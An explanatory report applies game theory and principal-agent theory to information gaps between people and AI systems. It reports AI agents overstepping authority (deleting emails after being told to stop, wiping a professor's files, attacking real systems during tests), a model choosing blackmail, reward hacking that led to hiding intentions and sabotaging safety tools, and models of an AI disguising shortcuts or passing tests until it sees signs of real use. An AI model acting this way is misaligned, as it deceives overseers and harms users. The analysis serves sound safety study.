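# Information asymmetry between people and AI systems: how each misreads the other's aims, options and reasoning, and why the effects of policies are hard to predict

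## What people and AI systems do not know about each other

Information asymmetry exists when one party to an interaction knows something relevant that the other does not. Economists have studied it since about 1970, mostly among people. For example, the seller of a used car knows its faults and the buyer does not, and a patient cannot tell how hard a doctor is trying. When people give work to AI systems, the asymmetry runs in both directions. The person does not know exactly what the system tends to do, what it can access, or how it makes decisions. The system has only partial information about what the person wants, will tolerate and will check. Predicting how the two will interact, or what a new rule would change, requires accounting for what each does not know about the other.

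In a small example of the problem from February 2026, Summer Yue connected OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to her email. Yue is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where she works on making AI systems do what people intend. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions, such as sending mail or editing files. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had behaved well on a test inbox for weeks. Her real inbox was much bigger, and the software appears to have dropped the instruction to wait when it compressed the inbox to fit the model's working memory. The agent started deleting emails and kept going after Yue told it to stop from her phone, so she had to run to her computer.

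Yue took the agent's good behaviour on the test inbox as evidence of how it would behave on the real one, and she expected that a message from her phone would stop it. If the instruction to wait had indeed been lost, the agent had a task and no indication that Yue wanted to be asked first. When she asked whether it remembered being told to wait, it answered, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it, you're right to be upset." This is hard to reconcile with the instruction having been lost, unless her question had just supplied it again. Either way, the answer is poor evidence of what went wrong.

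Such overstepping is common in tests, though the rate in everyday use may differ. SmarterArticles reports that researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon found that in 19.2 per cent of runs, agents acted outside the authority their users had granted. Not every such act does damage. For example, *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of failure, includes an agent that reacts to its user's own pull request (a proposed code change) without being asked.

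### The parts of an interaction

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on other parties' decisions, has terms for describing this situation. The players are Yue and her agent. Each has an action space, the set of things it can do. The agent can delete, archive, suggest or wait, and Yue can read its suggestions, approve them unread, or switch it off. Each player has some information about the situation and holds beliefs, expressed as probabilities, about what it doesn't know. Utility is a number assigned to each outcome, higher for outcomes the player wants more. A decision rule specifies what a player does in each situation it may meet, for example "delete newsletters, ask about everything else".

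In *Generative AI as Economic Agents*, Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024) argue that an AI system can be modelled as having a utility because training leaves it acting as though it were maximising some implicit preferences, whether or not it wants anything. These preferences may differ from the user's, and the user does not control them. In their model, the AI's utility depends on the facts and the conversation, but never directly on how things turn out for the user. A chatbot rewarded in training for advice that sounds helpful will therefore tend to give that kind of advice, whether or not it helps. In one case they construct, the AI says only true things and a rational user still gains nothing, because the AI emphasises striking facts over representative ones. Their AI only advises, and the user can veto everything that matters, whereas Yue's agent had already gone beyond that role.

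An equilibrium is a set of decision rules in which no player can gain by changing only its own rule. Suppose the agent asks before every deletion and Yue reads every request. If the requests are nearly always sensible, she would save time by approving them unread, so this pair of rules is not an equilibrium. But if she approves everything unread, an agent whose training rewarded finished work has no reason to hold back doubtful deletions, and reading becomes worthwhile again. With these utilities, Yue reads some of the requests in equilibrium. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone, and it requires each player to be roughly right about the other's decision rule, so cases where each side has its own picture of the game need a separate theory.

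### Where an agent's behaviour comes from

Developers build a language model in stages. They first train a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or more adjustable numbers called parameters, to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing. To do this well, the network has to learn grammar, facts, and how people and fictional characters tend to behave. Developers then train the model on examples of good answers and on rewards. In reward training, the model attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

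Whoever deploys the model then adds written instructions and connects it to tools such as a mail account, a browser or a command line. Surrounding software runs the actions the model chooses and feeds the results back to it. A model can take into account only a limited amount of text at one time, called its context window. Yue's instruction apparently vanished from this "working memory".

Developers publish documents describing the character and priorities they want an AI system to have, and they train it towards them, but training produces numerical parameters, not a list of aims that the program can look up. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) point out in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that one can read all the parameters and still not know what computation they carry out together.

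Even developers have to investigate why their models behave as they do. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic looked into why its model Claude had chosen blackmail and concluded that the original source was internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a November 2025 paper in which Anthropic trained an experimental model on real coding tasks and studied what happened when it learned to cheat for reward. The model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained or told it to do any of this. Anthropic needed experiments to find this out even though it had the parameters and the training data, which users do not have.

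### Private information among people

The classical theory starts from a market. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) showed that private information can prevent trade that would benefit everybody. ("Lemon" is American slang for a bad car.) *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2001), the background paper for the economics prize that George Akerlof shared with Michael Spence and Joseph Stiglitz, gives a version with two quality levels that is easy to illustrate with numbers.

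Suppose a good car is worth $8,000 to its owner and $10,000 to a buyer, while a lemon is worth $3,000 to its owner and $4,000 to a buyer. Buyers know that half the cars are lemons but can't tell which, so they will pay at most the average, $7,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so the good cars leave the market. Buyers realize this, the price falls to $4,000 or less, and only lemons sell. Each good car that goes unsold loses a potential gain of $2,000. With these figures, good cars can stay on the market if lemons make up no more than a third of the total, but above that share they all leave.

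The outcome is worse in Akerlof's own example, where no car sells at any price even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and a car of quality *x* is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer. At a price of 1, only owners of cars below quality 1 will sell, so the average quality on offer is 0.5. A car of that quality is worth 0.75 to a buyer, which is less than the price. If the price falls to 0.75, the owners of the best remaining cars withdraw them, and the average car on offer is then worth about 0.56 to a buyer. At any price *p* up to 2, the average car on offer is worth three quarters of *p* to a buyer, and above 2 the shortfall is larger.

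Even when a seller is honest and wants to reveal the truth, a buyer cannot take the seller's word for it. Spence's answer was signalling, in which the informed side does something that would cost a lower-quality party more, as when a dealer offers a guarantee. Signalling works only if the difference in cost is large enough. Stiglitz studied screening, in which the uninformed side offers a menu of options and people sort themselves by what they choose. For example, an insurer can offer a cheap policy that leaves part of any loss with the customer, and mostly low-risk customers will take it. The quality of AI services can also be hidden from buyers.

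The car's faults are a hidden type, a characteristic that one party has before any deal and the other cannot see. A hidden action is something one party does later that the other cannot observe. Textbooks call these "adverse selection" and "moral hazard", terms that come from insurance. Both belong to the principal-agent problem, in which a principal relies on an agent (in this older sense, a person or a firm) whose choices affect them both. Kenneth Arrow's *The Economics of Agency* (1984) adds that hidden action is a hard problem only if the outcome depends partly on luck, since otherwise the principal could work out from the result what the agent did. It also describes a broader kind of hidden information, in which the principal may see every action but not know whether it was right, because the agent has seen something the principal has not. Patients are in this position with their doctors.

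Rauba and colleagues illustrate hidden action with a mine owner who cannot see whether a worker digs hard. A worker who digs hard finds $2,000 of gold with probability 2/3 and $500 otherwise; if the worker slacks, the odds reverse. With a fixed wage, the worker slacks, so the owner pays the lowest wage, zero, and expects $1,000. If the owner offers a $100 bonus for the larger find, digging hard raises the worker's expected pay by about $33, which in the example is just enough to make up for the effort. The worker then digs hard even though the owner still cannot see it, and the owner expects about $1,433.

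### How far the theory fits AI

Rauba and colleagues propose treating delegation to language models in the same way. They identify three sources of private information: material in an agent's context window that its supervisor has not seen, parameters that nobody can interpret, and reasoning that the agent reveals selectively or not at all. A user choosing a model cannot fully observe its characteristics (hidden type), and a user who sees only the finished work cannot observe how the model produced it (hidden action).

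The fit is loose in places. Their argument also depends on a conflict of goals, for which they cite mainly tests in simulated settings, whereas Yue's problem can arise without one. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, note that unequal information prevents cooperation even between parties with the same goal when there is too much to communicate or too little time. Unlike the mine owner, who sets the bonus, a user does not set the rewards that shaped a model in training. Arrow himself thought that the standard models missed a good deal. A doctor's fee does not depend on whether the patient recovers, and professional ethics, learned in training, provide much of the motivation that the theory attributes to money. Training has a somewhat similar role for a language model, but a user knows much less about what it instilled.

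AI agents differ most from the agents in classical principal-agent theory in what they know. The classical agent knows more than the principal, while an AI agent knows more than its user about some things and much less about others. Immorlica and colleagues model a search in which the user knows what she wants but not which options are feasible, and the AI knows the options but not her wants, so she has to describe them. If the developer has built in a penalty that steers the AI away from certain results, she may do better by misdescribing her wants to offset the penalty, though this can backfire when she is unsure what is feasible. A user's stated wish is therefore imperfect evidence of her real one, even when her aims and the AI's are broadly aligned.

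User complaints show that agents sometimes assume too much freedom to act and sometimes too little. Among the user reports classified in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 7.5 per cent concerned agents that went beyond the scope of the task, 4.2 per cent agents that took consequential steps without asking, and 1.2 per cent agents that asked when they should have proceeded. What a user wants or allows also varies with time and activity. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), another classification of failures, includes agents that drift away from what the user currently wants and agents that carry a permission granted for one purpose into other activities. People also change how they supervise agents. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* summarises an Anthropic study of its coding agent in which experienced users approved fewer individual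 steps but interrupted more often.

| | What people may not know about the AI | What the AI may not know about people |
|---|---|---|
| Aims | Which tendencies training left in it, beyond what its instructions ask for | What the user wants now, including everything the user never thought to mention |
| Action space | What its tools and old permissions still let it reach | What the user is able to see, undo or stop, and how quickly |
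| Beliefs | Which instructions are still in its context window; whether it takes a real system for a test | What the user thinks it is allowed to do, or thinks it has already done |
| Reasoning | Whether the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the action | How the user decides what to check and what to approve unread |

### Uncertainty, misperception and unawareness

A gap in any cell of the table can take three forms, which call for different remedies. One is uncertainty, where a party knows the possibilities and gives each some probability. Akerlof's buyers are uncertain, and so is a user who has read that agents overstep in a fifth of test runs and wonders whether hers will. Better evidence, insurance or a backup all help.

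Misperception is a definite belief that is false. In 2026 several Claude models attacked real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were online, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The people involved were also mistaken. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) traces the open connection to a misunderstanding between the company and a testing partner. Correcting the models' false belief may not be enough to prevent such attacks. When Anthropic edited the transcript of one incident to make it clearer that the setting was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and still took offensive actions, so the false belief explains only part of its behavior.

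A party that is unaware of a possibility has not considered it and so assigns it no probability at all. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber pages. Claude deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes, which he later recovered through Dropbox. It seems likely that Baude did not think about losing the files when he assigned such a routine task. If so, he made no estimate of that risk, and more data about the risks he had considered would not have helped him.

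### Two meanings of "policy"

The word "policy" causes needless confusion in this field because it has two meanings. In machine learning, and in the work of Rauba and colleagues, a policy is a decision rule that maps what a system has observed to what it does next. In government and business, a policy is a rule, incentive or restriction that somebody sets for others. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) uses the second sense, for rules that users write for their own agents. Participants supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, of which 11 served the day's goals and 7 went beyond them. Spending, sending and deleting each included actions of both kinds, so a flat ban on deletion would also have blocked a deletion that the user's goals required.

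From here on, this report uses "decision rule" for the first meaning and "policy" only for the second. A policy works through decision rules, which can change in response to it. Suppose an employer orders that agents get approval before deleting anything. Staff who face forty requests a day may start approving them unread, and an agent whose training rewarded finished work may archive what it would otherwise have deleted. The policy effect is the change in outcomes after all such adjustments. It can be much smaller than one would expect from the order, or even go in the opposite direction.

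## Writing down the game when each side has its own picture of it

Predicting what a user and an AI system will do requires writing down the game they are playing, including what each believes about the other. Those beliefs are the hardest part to write down, and game theorists model them in several ways. A small example shows where the models' predictions differ. A user asks an AI system for a market report. The AI can do the work thoroughly or take a shortcut that looks the same at first glance. The user can accept the report or check it, which takes time. The first number in each cell is the user's utility and the second is the AI's.

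| | AI is thorough | AI takes a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| User accepts | 4, 2 | 0, 3 |
| User checks | 3, 2 | 2, 0 |

Checking good work lowers the user's payoff by 1, but checking bad work saves her from the worst outcome. The AI gains a little if she accepts a shortcut and does worst if she catches one.

If both know all this, no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium, for the same reason as with Yue and her agent's requests. Each side has to vary its choice from job to job. Let *p* be the share of jobs on which the AI is thorough. Accepting gives the user 4*p* on average, and checking gives her 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. The two are equal when *p* is 2/3. Let *q* be the share of jobs that the user accepts. Thorough work always gives the AI 2, and a shortcut gives it 3*q* on average. These are equal when *q* is also 2/3. The user then gets about 2.67 per job and the AI gets 2. On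 two jobs in nine, she accepts a shortcut without knowing it.

### Types and a common prior

In practice the user does not know the AI's utilities. The economist John Harsanyi found a way to handle this in the late 1960s, and *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) summarises it. Harsanyi gave each player a type, which contains the player's private information about its payoffs and beliefs. Chance draws the types at the start from a probability distribution that everybody knows, called the common prior. Each player sees its own type and uses the prior to work out how likely the others' types are. The players then all know the game and are uncertain only about which types chance drew for the others, so the usual methods apply.

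Suppose some AI systems are careful and always prefer to be thorough, while the rest are opportunistic and have the utilities in the table. If 90 per cent are careful and both sides know it, the user accepts everything, because accepting is worth 3.6 to her and checking only 2.9. Every opportunistic system then takes shortcuts, and none is caught. If only half are careful, accepting everything would be worse for her than checking. In equilibrium the opportunistic systems are then thorough a third of the time, which brings the overall rate of thorough work back to 2/3, and her payoff is 2.67 again. As long as careful systems make up less than two thirds, adding more of them does not raise her payoff, because the remaining opportunistic systems take shortcuts more often.

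This approach works best when both sides draw on the same evidence, such as a known rate of shortcuts. Its weakness is that it assumes a common prior, which means beliefs can differ only because information differs, and nobody can be certain of something false. Foxabbott and colleagues cite a textbook result that beliefs fitting a common prior are vanishingly rare among all the combinations players could hold. That result concerns mathematical possibilities, and people who live in the same world do tend towards similar beliefs, but a user and an AI system share less experience than two used-car dealers do.

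### Separate games, and beliefs about beliefs

Suppose the user is certain that the AI always prefers thoroughness, when in fact it is opportunistic. No common prior that allows for the truth can produce her belief, so the analyst has to write down more than one game. Foxabbott and colleagues do this with influence diagrams, which are charts of chance events, decisions and utilities, with arrows showing what affects what and which facts a player sees before deciding. They arrange the diagrams in a tree whose root is the game as it really is. One branch for each player leads from the root to the game that player believes is being played, and further branches lead to the games that player thinks the others believe in, and so on.

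For the user and her AI, the root is the table above. The user's branch holds a game in which the AI is thorough whatever she does, so she accepts and expects 4. If the AI's branch holds the true game and a correct picture of her mistake, the AI can work out that she will accept, so it takes the shortcut. It gets 3 and she gets 0.

The AI can also be the one that is mistaken about the game. In an example from Foxabbott and colleagues, a person tests whether an AI system reports its capability honestly. The system is highly capable with probability 0.1. It gets 1 if the person deploys it and −1 otherwise. The person can see the true capability, and gets 1 for deploying an honest system, −5 for deploying a dishonest one and 0 for not deploying. The AI, however, believes that it is in a test for dangerous capabilities, in which the person cannot see its true capability and wants to reject highly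 capable systems, so it always reports low capability. When its capability is high, the person sees the lie and rejects a system they would have deployed if it had been honest. The AI's average utility is 0.8 and the person's is 0.9, but each would have got 1 if the AI had been honest. These two decision rules are not an equilibrium of the real game or of the game the AI believes in, so an analyst who solved either one would not predict this outcome.

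Foxabbott and colleagues prove that an equilibrium for the whole tree exists when the game is finite and players remember what they have seen and done. But this equilibrium permits strange predictions, because it puts no limits on what a player does in a game that the player considers impossible. The person may act at random in the game that only the AI believes in, and nothing explains why the AI should expect that from someone it considers rational. They instead propose cutting the tree off at some depth, assuming a simple decision rule at the bottom, and working upwards, giving each player the best response to what it expects of the other.

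Two false beliefs can keep each other from being discovered. Suppose the user still thinks that the AI always prefers thoroughness, while the AI wrongly expects her to check everything. The AI expects to get 0 from a shortcut, so it does thorough work. She accepts the work without checking and gets 4, as she predicted. The AI gets the 2 it expected, because thorough work gives it 2 whether or not she checks. Unless the AI can see that she didn't check, neither side is surprised. Game theorists call this a self-confirming equilibrium.

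The user cannot discover her mistake from a long run of good work. If both sides knew the game and played the equilibrium, ten thorough jobs in a row would happen less than 2 per cent of the time, so such a run is good evidence against that explanation. But an AI that prefers thoroughness and an AI that expects checks would both certainly produce the run, so she cannot use it to tell which one she has. She also gets 4 per job while both beliefs are false, which is more than she would get if both sides knew everything. If only the AI learned the truth, she would get 0 instead of 4, and she could not have predicted the drop from her records.

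### How many steps ahead each side thinks

Level-k models also work upwards from a simple rule. Economists developed them in the 1990s for games where people try to guess each other's guesses. A level-0 player follows some fixed rule without thinking about the other side. A level-1 player responds to level 0, a level-2 player responds to level 1, and so on. In the accept-or-check game, suppose a level-0 AI just does what the user asked.

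| Level | Player | Expects the other side to | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI | (no expectation) | Be thorough |
| 1 | User | Be thorough | Accept |
| 2 | AI | Accept | Take a shortcut |
| 3 | User | Take a shortcut | Check |
| 4 | AI | Check | Be thorough |
| 5 | User | Be thorough | Accept |

From level 4 the choices repeat, so the prediction depends entirely on how many levels ahead each side reasons. Thinking further ahead helps a side only if the other is about one level behind. Against a level-1 user, for example, a level-2 AI gets 3 and she gets 0. A level-4 AI gets only 2 and she gets 4, because it assumes a suspicion she doesn't have.

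People usually reason through only a few layers of what each side thinks about the other. Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2022), in *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis*, give each side a picture of the task, of itself and of the other, and leave out deeper layers for this reason. Because people's reasoning is limited in this way, level-k is a reasonable choice for a first encounter, before either side has had time to learn. Its predictions are only as good as the evidence for the starting rule and the depth of reasoning, and an analyst who chooses these after seeing the result can make level-k fit any outcome of this game.

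### Actions that a player has not thought of

In all these models a player has an opinion about every possibility, even if only that its probability is zero, but someone who has never thought of a possibility has no opinion about it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) notes that economists proved in the 1990s that standard models, which use one list of possible states of the world for everybody, cannot represent this unawareness in any interesting form. In 2006 Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper solved this problem by using several lists, some richer than others. A person who reasons with a poor list cannot express an event that only a richer list contains. Joseph Halpern and Leandro Rêgo took a related approach to games played in turns, where each player may have its own version of the game with some moves missing.

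Suppose the AI has a third option, a shortcut that it disguises so well that checking finds nothing. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) includes an action of this kind in a model of AI testing and calls it "pretend". Say that a disguised shortcut always gives the AI 2.5, and gives the user 0 if she accepts and −1 if she checks. A user who knows everything in the original table but has not thought of the disguise will accept two thirds of the time and expect 2.67. The AI then gets 2 from thorough work, 2 from a plain shortcut and 2.5 from a disguised one, so it always chooses the disguise, and she gets −0.33 on average. She is right about everything she has considered, and checking more often would make her worse off.

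Models of contracts between people often assume that the principal has foreseen events that the agent has not. Brunnermeier points out that with AI, the principal may be the one who overlooks something. The analyst can overlook it too. A model of unawareness is useful only if the analyst knows what the player is missing. If nobody has thought of the disguised shortcut, it will be missing from every version of the game.

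### Brunnermeier's "asymmetric understanding"

Markus Brunnermeier, an economist at Princeton, thinks AI could make this kind of ignorance common. In his paper for the August 2026 Jackson Hole meeting of central bankers, he presents this as an adverse scenario that people should prepare for. In principal-agent theory, the agent's type or action is hidden, but both sides can describe the possibilities. He argues that with AI, the decision rule itself is hidden, and a person "cannot, even in principle" interpret it in the concepts she has.

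He starts by defining understanding relative to a question. An agent understands something if its picture of the world gives an answer that no further correct detail would change. The question must specify what one wants to know, which changes in circumstances the answer must survive, and how much error, *ε*, is acceptable. Write *a*(*M*, *i*) for the answer that picture *M* gives under change *i*. Then *M* amounts to understanding if |*a*(*M*, *i*) − *a*(*M′*, *i*)| ≤ *ε* for every correct and more detailed picture *M′* and every specified change *i*. One can refute a claim to understanding by finding a detail that overturns the answer, but one can never finally confirm it.

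The user whose false belief looked confirmed shows why the list of changes matters. She believes the AI likes to be thorough, and this correctly predicts how it will do tomorrow's job. But it also leads her to predict that the AI would stay thorough after learning that she never checks, which is wrong. If she knew that the AI is thorough because it expects checks, she would predict the opposite. She therefore understands the AI well enough to predict tomorrow's job, but not how it would respond to that change.

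Brunnermeier defines understanding between two parties as asymmetric if one understands how the other will respond in the relevant situations, while the other's best available picture of the first does not provide that understanding and so "systematically misreads it". Both conditions must hold, so the definition excludes an opaque system that behaves erratically and understands no one, as well as two AI traders that cannot understand each other. He expects the asymmetry to favour AI because language models learn from an enormous amount of what people have written about themselves, while people have no comparable source on AI. He concedes that people have local, private and unwritten knowledge that the training data may lack.

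His main example is move 37 in the second game of Go between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Professional commentators first thought the move was a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win. He contrasts this with aspirin, which doctors used from 1899 although nobody explained how it works until 1971. The explanation did not change how they prescribed it. They already understood aspirin well enough for their purposes because its effects are stable and it does not adapt to the people studying it. An AI agent may change its behaviour when people respond to it, so its past effects are a less reliable guide to its future ones.

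Move 37 fits the definition only in part. It shows that experts misread the program, but it doesn't establish that the program could anticipate people. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo put the chance of a person making that move at 1 in 10,000, so it did have some estimate of human play. But recognising a strong move doesn't require predicting how a particular opponent will respond across many situations. The example also counts against the words "even in principle", because by Brunnermeier's own account the asymmetry disappeared once commentators had worked out the logic of the move. Elsewhere in the paper he requires only that the decision rule be unexplainable "in practice", which is a weaker claim and easier to defend.

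### Whether people can learn what an AI has learned

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether translation is possible. They searched AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, for ideas that people did not yet have. They compared the line of play the program preferred with inferior lines it had considered, and looked in its internal numbers for a direction that separated the two. They kept a candidate only if it helped another AI to learn and contained information missing from human games. They then showed four leading grandmasters positions that illustrated each idea, and the grandmasters found AlphaZero's moves more often than before.

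One of the ideas led AlphaZero to pull its queen back and regroup on the other side of the board, in a position where most players would attack the king. Schut and colleagues say that such ideas are hard to name without oversimplifying them. The grandmasters learned them from examples, so people can acquire part of an AI's decision rule without having words for it. But the study was small, its players were exceptional, and the researchers had selected the ideas for being teachable, so it doesn't show how much of an AI's knowledge people can't learn.

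Go players have learned from AI on a larger scale. *Computers and chess masters* reports that the quality of human decisions in Go was fairly stable until a strong free program appeared in early 2017, then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and by two points in under two years. Korean players who were doing military service and had no access to the programs did not improve significantly, which suggests that the programs caused the improvement. Board games are a favourable case for learning from AI, because the rules never change and anyone can replay a position as often as they like. A Go program also plays the same way when somebody is studying it, whereas an AI agent might change its behaviour if it has information that its user may check.

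Superior play also does not guarantee that the AI understands. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a way to beat the Go program KataGo by surrounding and capturing a ring-shaped group of its stones. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method and convincingly beat several superhuman programs without computer help. KataGo's developers then trained it on such positions. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a new attacker still won 56 per cent of its games against the improved version, even when KataGo searched extensively before each move. A person can handle these shapes easily. Who misreads whom therefore depends on the question, as Brunnermeier's definition allows. A general claim that AI understands people better than they understand it needs evidence from each domain.

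In *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*, his reply at Jackson Hole, Raghuram Rajan asks whether people are any less misaligned or unexplainable than AI. Banks cannot read borrowers' minds, but they protect themselves with collateral, which works whatever the borrower is thinking. He also doubts that the contest will be between people and AI, since people will have AI on their side. Brunnermeier's paper partly answers the comparison with people. Centuries of experience have taught us how much detail we need to predict human behaviour for a given purpose, and nobody yet has that experience with AI agents. This difference is real, but experience could reduce it.

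### Whether principal-agent theory already covers it

Rauba and colleagues, who treat delegation to language models as a principal-agent problem, see less need for new concepts. They apply principal-agent theory even to scheming, in which an AI pursues hidden goals of its own. An AI that is secretly working against its principal now is a case of hidden action, and one that behaves well to gain trust it will exploit later is hiding its type. They think these behaviours don't need the separate names that AI safety researchers have given them.

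A formal argument supports their view. Harsanyi's types can contain any private information, so an analyst could define a separate type for every possible decision rule and treat a hidden rule as a hidden type. But the theory gives useful answers only when the list of types is short. The accept-or-check game had a definite solution with two types of AI and a known share of each, but if every rule has its own type, any mixture of thorough work and shortcuts is compatible with some prior. If the rule depends on distinctions that no person has thought of, the analyst cannot draw up the list at all.

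The theory's remedies depend on the same missing information. The mine owner in the earlier example could calculate a bonus of $100 because he knew what effort cost the worker and how it affected the chance of finding gold. Rauba and colleagues admit that it is unclear what a contract with an AI would be, and suggest treating the AI's public release as the moment of agreement. They also argue that utility maximisation suits AI better than it suits people, because developers train AI to optimise an objective. But a system trained towards an objective may not pursue it. Brunnermeier imagines a trading system that learns from decades of falling interest rates. It may simply learn to hold long-term bonds, and keep holding them when rates rise.

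He adds that asking the AI may not help either. Economists can often design a scheme in which people do best by revealing their type truthfully. But an AI's description of itself comes from the same opaque process it is supposed to describe, and may not correspond to any type at all. Principal-agent theory therefore describes the user's situation correctly but doesn't supply the numbers she needs to apply it.

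### What copying and testing can reveal

In other respects AI systems are much easier to study than people. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, point out that one can copy an AI agent, read its code and run it in a simulated setting. They study cooperation between AI agents and use a game about trust to illustrate the effect of simulation. One player can send $10 to another, who receives three times as much and may send some of it back. A selfish receiver would keep all $30, so a sender who expects this sends nothing. If the sender can first simulate the receiver, a receiver holding $30 may be the simulation. Keeping everything would then lead the sender to send the real receiver nothing, so it may do better to return a share. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* proves that if lack of trust is the only obstacle to cooperation, simulation allows outcomes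 that are better for both players.

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) observes that companies can also have this kind of openness, since they can read each other's bylaws. Because a neural network's parameters are so hard to interpret, copying and testing the network matter more than reading it.

How much tests reveal about an AI depends on what it can tell about its situation. Kovařík and colleagues work through a case in which a company runs 1,000 tests on a coding assistant, then uses it 10,000 times if it writes no insecure code in the tests. They assume even odds that the assistant is misaligned. If a misaligned assistant wrote insecure code on a fixed 1 per cent of tasks, passing every test would reduce the chance of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. But a misaligned assistant that is strategic and can recognise the tests will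 pass them all, so the company learns nothing about its intentions.

If the misaligned assistant cannot distinguish tests from real use, it has to choose one rate *p* of insecure code for both. Its chance of passing is (1 − *p*)^1000 and its gain afterwards is proportional to *p*, so its expected gain is greatest at *p* = 1/1001. At that rate it has about a 37 per cent chance of passing, and if it passes, it plants about 10 flaws in 10,000 uses. Testing therefore catches most misaligned assistants and limits how often the others plant flaws. This analysis assumes only that the AI behaves as if it were reasoning strategically, not that it has desires or consciousness.

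Real cases are likely to fall between these extremes. A copy runs the same model but may face different circumstances, as Summer Yue found when her agent moved from a test inbox to her real one. Uncertainty about what is real can also do harm. The Claude models that attacked real computer systems had been told they were in a simulation, and in that case the belief did not restrain them.

Small clues can also make a large difference. Suppose real use sometimes contains a sign that never appears in a test, such as a genuine customer's records. Kovařík and colleagues show that if such signs are common enough, a misaligned AI may do best by behaving well until it sees one. It then passes every test, and running more tests would not show the company what the AI will do when the sign appears.

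## Finding out what an AI system is trying to achieve

The accept-or-check game could be solved because its table listed the AI's utilities. Real systems don't come with such a table, so anyone who wants to predict what a system will do has to estimate its aims from other evidence. "Aims" here means the outcomes that the system's behaviour tends to bring about across many situations. The easiest method is to assume that the system is like a person. With more effort, one can ask the system about its aims, read what its developer has published, watch its choices, test it in tempting situations, or examine its internal workings.

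### Assuming that it is like us

Projection means predicting an AI by assuming that it resembles people in general, or oneself. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, measured how strongly people do this. In January 2025 they recruited 300 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for online studies. Participants first made nine economic choices for themselves, with small amounts of real money at stake. They decided how much to bet, how much extra they wanted for waiting another month, how much to give a stranger, and what to do in two strategic games. They then predicted what an AI chatbot (OpenAI's GPT-4o) had chosen on behalf of a busy user in the same nine problems and one new one. They saw the chatbot's exact instructions and earned 10 cents for each prediction within 10 per cent of its average choice.

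| Problem (averages) | People chose | People predicted | GPT-4o chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| The same, if the stranger receives double | 29 | 33 | 64 |
| Tokens bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. GPT-4o defected nine times out of ten, while people expected it to cooperate about as often as they themselves did.

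He and colleagues used a measure of relative accuracy for such predictions. If *P* is the average prediction, *Y* the AI's average choice and *X* the average human choice, the score is 1 − |*P* − *Y*| / (|*P* − *Y*| + |*P* − *X*|). A prediction that matches the AI scores 1, one that matches people scores 0, and one halfway between scores 0.5. For the prisoner's dilemma, the prediction was 41 points from the AI's rate and 6 from the human rate, so the score was 1 − 41/47, or 0.13. All nine scores were between 0.08 and 0.20.

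These low scores slightly overstate people's accuracy, because the measure ignores direction. In the betting problem in the table, people expected the AI to bet a little more than they did, but it bet much less. Their prediction scored 0.15, although the human average, which scores 0, would have been closer. In the other eight problems, they guessed the direction correctly but greatly underestimated the difference.

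People also projected their individual tastes onto the AI. Someone who gave the stranger 10 tokens more than average predicted that the AI would give about 3.5 more. Everyone was predicting the same number, the AI's average choice, so this variation came from the participants. Those who gave more also expected the AI to give away more of 200 tokens, a problem they had not faced themselves, so they were not simply repeating their earlier answers. The amount they had bet was a far weaker predictor of this expectation.

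He and colleagues found no evidence that people who used AI more made better predictions or projected less. Ordinary use may not teach people to make such predictions, since asking a chatbot to improve an email doesn't show them how it would bet.

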